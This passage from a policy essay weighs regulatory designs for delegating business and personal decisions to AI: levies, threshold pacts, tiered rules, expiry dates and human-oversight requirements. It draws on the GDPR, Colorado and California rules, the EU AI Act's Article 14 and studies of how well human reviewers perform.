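| Who has to comply | Anyone using personal data, except for purely personal or household purposes | Anyone doing business in the state, whatever their size | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their income from selling or sharing data |
| When the rule applies | A machine alone makes a significant decision | The machine's output affects the outcome, even if a human decides | The business uses the output without human involvement |
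| What a business gains by having a human decide | It escapes the prohibition | Little | It escapes the duties |

The last row matters most for the competitive penalty. In California a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. A business that employs such a person doesn't have to provide the notices, opt-outs and appeals. The rules therefore make delegating slightly more burdensome than keeping a human involved.

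Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 reward human review less. They presume that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer would trigger the presumption, so businesses would have less reason to pay for one. The Chamber represents companies that want lighter duties, and the draft lets them rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined substantial information independently. But Crenshaw is right about the incentive. The opposite presumption would let a company escape its duties by paying someone to click "agree".

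All three sets of rules protect people who are subject to somebody else's AI, so they are only partial models for a law that limits what people may delegate to their own. An applicant gains rights against the furniture firm, but the rules don't cover the retired woman's grocery orders, because the GDPR exempts household activity and the American rules apply to organisations. None of the rules would require a human to set the price of a table or buy the timber for it, so the workshop owner would face the same pressure on her prices under all three.

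### What an opt-in would have to cost

Suppose a law let any furniture maker delegate pricing and buying after completing a procedure, such as taking a course, filing a plan and paying a consultant to check it. In the numerical example of the furniture trade, an owner who values involvement gains 2 by delegating if none of her rivals do and 3 if they all do. A procedure that costs less than 2 deters no one, while one that costs more than 3 deters every owner who values involvement, whatever her rivals do. An owner who is indifferent to involvement gains at least 6 by delegating, so he would still delegate at a cost of 5.

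When the cost is between 2 and 3, the result depends on how many owners are indifferent. At a cost of 2.5, an owner who values involvement keeps humans as long as fewer than half the firms delegate. If 30% of owners are indifferent, the rest can keep humans, but if 60% are, the rest delegate too, and the procedure adds paperwork without changing the outcome.

This is a problem for the usual opt-in, which is a form and a warning. If each unit in the example stands for £5,000 a year, the procedure would have to cost an owner more than £15,000 a year to protect those who want to stay involved. A simple form can still be worth having because it shows that the person understood what she was handing over, but it doesn't help the workshop owner.

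An expensive procedure would help her rivals' consultants more than it would help her. With no rule, every owner delegates and gets 7. If the procedure costs 4 and half the owners value involvement, that half keep humans and still get 7, while the others delegate and get 5.5 after paying for it. The procedure therefore leaves half the owners worse off and none better off. It would also be hardest on an owner like the upholsterer with chronic fatigue, who has the most to gain from delegating but the least energy for filling in forms.

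### A levy in place of paperwork

A levy has the same effect on owners' choices without wasting the money. If each firm that delegates must pay 4 to the state, owners who value involvement still keep humans, and the others still delegate and pay. If half the owners are of each kind, the two groups again get 7 and 5.5, but the state collects 2 for every firm in the trade. If it shares this money equally among all the owners, the two groups end up with 9 and 7.5, compared with 7 each if all delegate.

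That sum leaves out customers, who pay more for furniture when fewer firms delegate. The collective-action example supposed that a complete ban would cost customers 2 per firm. If they lose half as much when half the firms delegate, the designs compare as follows:

| Rule | Owner who values involvement | Indifferent owner | Average owner | Customers' loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
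| Procedure costing 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Procedure costing 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Levy of 4, shared among owners | 9 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 1 |
| Ban | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The levy is slightly better overall than no rule, since owners gain 1.25 on average and customers lose 1. The ban is worse than no rule. But most of the owners' gain under the levy comes from their customers, so it is hard to justify giving owners all the proceeds. The state could pay customers 1 per firm to compensate them and share the remaining 1 among owners. Owners who value involvement would then get 8 and delegating owners 6.5, leaving delegating owners 0.5 worse off than with no rule, compared with 1 worse off under a ban.

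The levy also lets each owner decide whether delegating is worth paying for, so one who badly needs it can still delegate even if others who would save only a little choose not to. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise preferred a tax to a prohibition for automation that puts workers out of their jobs.

Mill would not have accepted every levy of this kind. In *On Liberty* he argued that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain differs "only in degree" from prohibiting it, because the tax is a prohibition for anyone who can't afford it. The same objection would apply to a levy on the retired woman's AI intended to make her plan her own meals. A levy on furniture makers has a different purpose, since it carries out a wish that many of them share. Justifying it would still require evidence that they share that wish. A levy based on turnover would also be easier on small firms than a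 flat fee.

The tax would also be hard to collect. An indifferent owner could pay someone to approve the AI's prices without reading them, then declare that a human had set them. Unless the state could recognise real human involvement, it would mostly be taxing honest owners.

### Pacts that start when enough firms join

A threshold pact restricts liberty less than a levy, because it binds only those who sign, and only once enough others have signed. Suppose a trade has 100 workshops whose owners all value involvement, and the pact takes effect when 60 have joined. If exactly 60 have joined, none of them gains by leaving, because the pact would collapse.

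Owners outside the pact would still do better than its members. Raising the threshold to 95 makes the pact fairer and gives each member 9.7 instead of 7.6, but then six refusals can stop it. If half the owners are indifferent, a pact among all the others gives its members 7, the same as they would get without one, while the levy would give them 9.

A government can turn a pact into a rule for the whole trade. Under a 1937 American law, the Secretary of Agriculture can issue a "marketing order" that binds everyone who handles a crop in a region, usually after two thirds of the growers who vote approve it. Furniture makers could hold a similar vote on AI pricing. But the order would also bind owners who voted against it, so it would need the same justification as a ban. Critics have long said that marketing orders keep prices up, and a trade might want an order on AI for that purpose.

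### Tiers by interest, severity and size

A legislature can also restrict some decisions and leave the rest alone. Given the liberty objection, the most natural way to divide them is by whose interests are at stake. People could freely delegate decisions that mainly concern themselves, and would gain rights over decisions that others make about them. Colorado's bill roughly follows this pattern, covering decisions about a consumer in the listed fields and excluding low-stakes tasks such as routine scheduling and sorting customer enquiries.

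A second way to set the tiers is by how severe a mistake would be and how easily it could be reversed. If the furniture firm's AI wrongly refuses a £20 refund, the firm can pay it a week later. If the AI wrongly dismisses a carpenter, he may have lost his flat by the time anyone corrects the mistake. Small decisions also add up, so rule-makers should consider all the decisions that a standing authority covers. An AI that wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 refund requests a year turns away 100 customers, even though no single refusal is serious.

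These two tiers protect the people affected by decisions, but they do little about the competitive penalty. Prices and timber orders matter little to any one customer and are easy to change. A rule based on stakes would therefore let the workshop owner delegate them, although these are the decisions where the owner feels the most pressure to do so. A legislator who wants to relieve that pressure has to consider how owners compete and use a levy or a pact.

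Size is a third basis. California applies its rules only above certain thresholds. According to Alston & Bird, the California and New York laws on the most advanced AI models impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold can spare the upholsterer with little harm to other owners, and it fits the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* about large organisations.

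A firm just below a size threshold has a reason to stay there, or to split in two rather than cross it. A threshold can also miss concentration among AI suppliers. If 5,000 small workshops buy the same pricing AI, one company's software sets most of the prices in the trade while every workshop stays under the limit. A law could deal with this by counting how many decisions a product makes as well as how large each customer is.

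### One scheme for the three cases

These pieces fit together into a fairly simple law. It would treat the retired woman, the furniture firm and the voter differently:

| | What she or it may delegate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Retired woman | Savings, groceries and appointments, without permission | She can withdraw the authority at any time, and the AI company must hand over her records |
| Furniture firm | Prices, purchases and first decisions on applicants | The directors renew the authority every two years and test a way back; applicants can ask for human review |
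| Voter | The choice of candidate, if she wishes | She casts the ballot herself |

The only liberty the woman would lose is the power to sign a contract she can't leave. The AI company would have to provide her records in a usable form to her or to a rival service. A few serious powers, such as cancelling treatment, would need her express agreement, as they sometimes do under a power of attorney.

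The AI's authority at the firm would lapse after two years unless the directors renewed it. Before renewing, they would have to set prices and make purchases for a week without the AI and record what went wrong. This would test whether the firm could revoke the delegation in practice, which a contract clause cannot show. A firm that failed would get time to train someone and try again.

An owner's loss from the test depends on when his rivals run it. If one indifferent owner ran it while all his rivals kept using AI, he would lose 7 a year for one week, or about 0.13. If the whole trade ran it in the same week, he would lose only about 0.02, because no rival could take his customers. Either loss is far too small to discourage delegation. The test preserves the ability to return to working without AI, but it does not relieve the workshop owner, who would still need a levy or a pact.

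A short list of decisions would require a named human, someone on the record with the authority to refuse and enough time to review the decision. The list would include casting a vote, where the human must be the voter. For firms, it could include dismissing an employee or cutting off a household's electricity, because these decisions severely harm someone who never chose the AI. The firm would be responsible for everything else its AI did. Alston & Bird report that California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

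### Article 14 and the human who watches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI, a category that includes hiring systems, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Unlike the named-human approach, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other features, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

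The duty was originally due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported at the end of April that negotiators had reached a political agreement on changes to the act. The compromise text in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

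Article 14 leaves firms a lot of freedom, because one overseer can watch thousands of decisions. The furniture firm could let its AI screen every applicant as long as someone competent could step in. Because the rule barely slows the firm down, it would not protect a rival who reads each application herself. The rule's value depends on whether the overseer notices problems.

### Whether the required human does anything

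In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often fail to tell the two apart. The policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt it, and then to submit the plan for public review.

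Newer experiments support the same worry. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, people chose those candidates up to 90% of the time. A law requiring a human to make the furniture firm's hiring decisions would have done little for these candidates, because humans already made every choice. However, the participants were not professional recruiters with jobs to lose, and taking a short test of their unconscious associations beforehand reduced the effect somewhat.

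Human judgment did better in an American court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, used a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which judges setting bail saw a computer's risk score in some cases and not in others. The score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, but replacing the judges with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. A current AI might do better than both the judges and this simple score, but these were experienced judges who answered for their decisions and considered each case.

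Approving every step may be a poor use of a person's attention. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding assistant let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in, although people who keep using such a tool may differ from those who give up. A law requiring approval of every action would push experienced users back towards the way new users work.

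If the furniture firm gives a manager ten minutes to approve 200 prices, she has three seconds for each. Her approval doesn't protect customers or slow competitors, and she may take the blame for a mistake she had no chance to catch. A rule that produces only such rubber-stamping restricts liberty without any benefit. It is worse than a levy, which at least raises money. The Chinese employees who padded their AI quotas with useless queries show how readily people comply with a rule in form only.

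A regulator can test whether a human reviewer catches wrong decisions. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the pictures that security staff watch, and count how many the staff notice. A regulator could have the furniture firm mix 50 invented, deliberately wrong dismissals into a year's cases and count how many the named human refuses. If she refuses 45, the rule is protecting employees, but if she refuses only two, the legislature should give her more time, redesign her job or repeal the rule. Such tests would be too much trouble for decisions like how to price a chair, which is another reason to keep the list of decisions requiring human review short.

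### A right to a better decision

Some scholars think laws should stop requiring human decision-makers at all. The legal scholar Aziz Huq made this case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he finds each of the usual reasons for such a right too weak. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains and endorses Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Both pieces are about government decisions.

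Officials often give no reasons for their decisions and cannot always say what moved them, so humans are not clearly easier to understand than machines. Humans are also biased, and engineers can at least measure and correct a machine's bias. On dignity, Huq points out that a hurried official who ranks a welfare claimant and airs her failings can humiliate her more than a computer would. If a machine decides badly, he thinks she deserves a "better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". Coglianese adds that people already choose automation in private life, such as when they sell a car through an app or settle an eBay dispute without speaking to anyone.

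This is a strong argument against human review that exists only to prevent mistakes. An applicant to the furniture firm who wants a fair chance should prefer a tested AI to a tired manager who copies its answer. The argument also applies to the retired woman, who delegates partly because she expects the AI to do better. But a right to the better decision depends on being able to show which decision is better. Huq wants agencies to test and audit their systems, and someone independent has to do this for a small firm that can't afford it. Until then, an appeal to a person may be the applicant's only protection.

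Huq and Coglianese also leave room for humans where a decision requires a fundamental choice of values, as voting does. The workshop owner, by contrast, wants to price her tables herself and doesn't claim to do it better than an AI. Evidence about the quality of her prices can't show whether a levy that lets her set them herself is worth its cost to customers.

### Expiry dates

Huq warned that a right to a human decision might hinder improvement. Giving a rule an expiry date can reduce that risk. A human reviewer who catches many mistakes in 2027 may catch hardly any in 2030, because the AI makes fewer. If the levy on furniture makers lapsed after five years, the legislature would have to ask owners whether they still valued involvement, and count what customers had paid for it, before renewing the levy. The presumption of liberty supports expiry dates because they keep the burden of argument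 on those who want the restriction.

Colorado has instead made its leniency temporary. For now, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing. In a late version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly set that requirement to end on 1 January 2030. Businesses get time to learn, and ignoring the same duties then becomes riskier without a new vote.

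An expiry date is dangerous where a lapse would be hard to undo. A legislature can let a rule end in a day, but a trade that then dismisses everyone who knows how to set prices may need years to train replacements. That risk is tolerable for the furniture trade, particularly if firms keep testing whether they can return to having people set prices. The rule that a voter must cast her own ballot should have no expiry date, because if it lapsed and AI products cast most of the votes in an election, the winners would decide whether to restore it.
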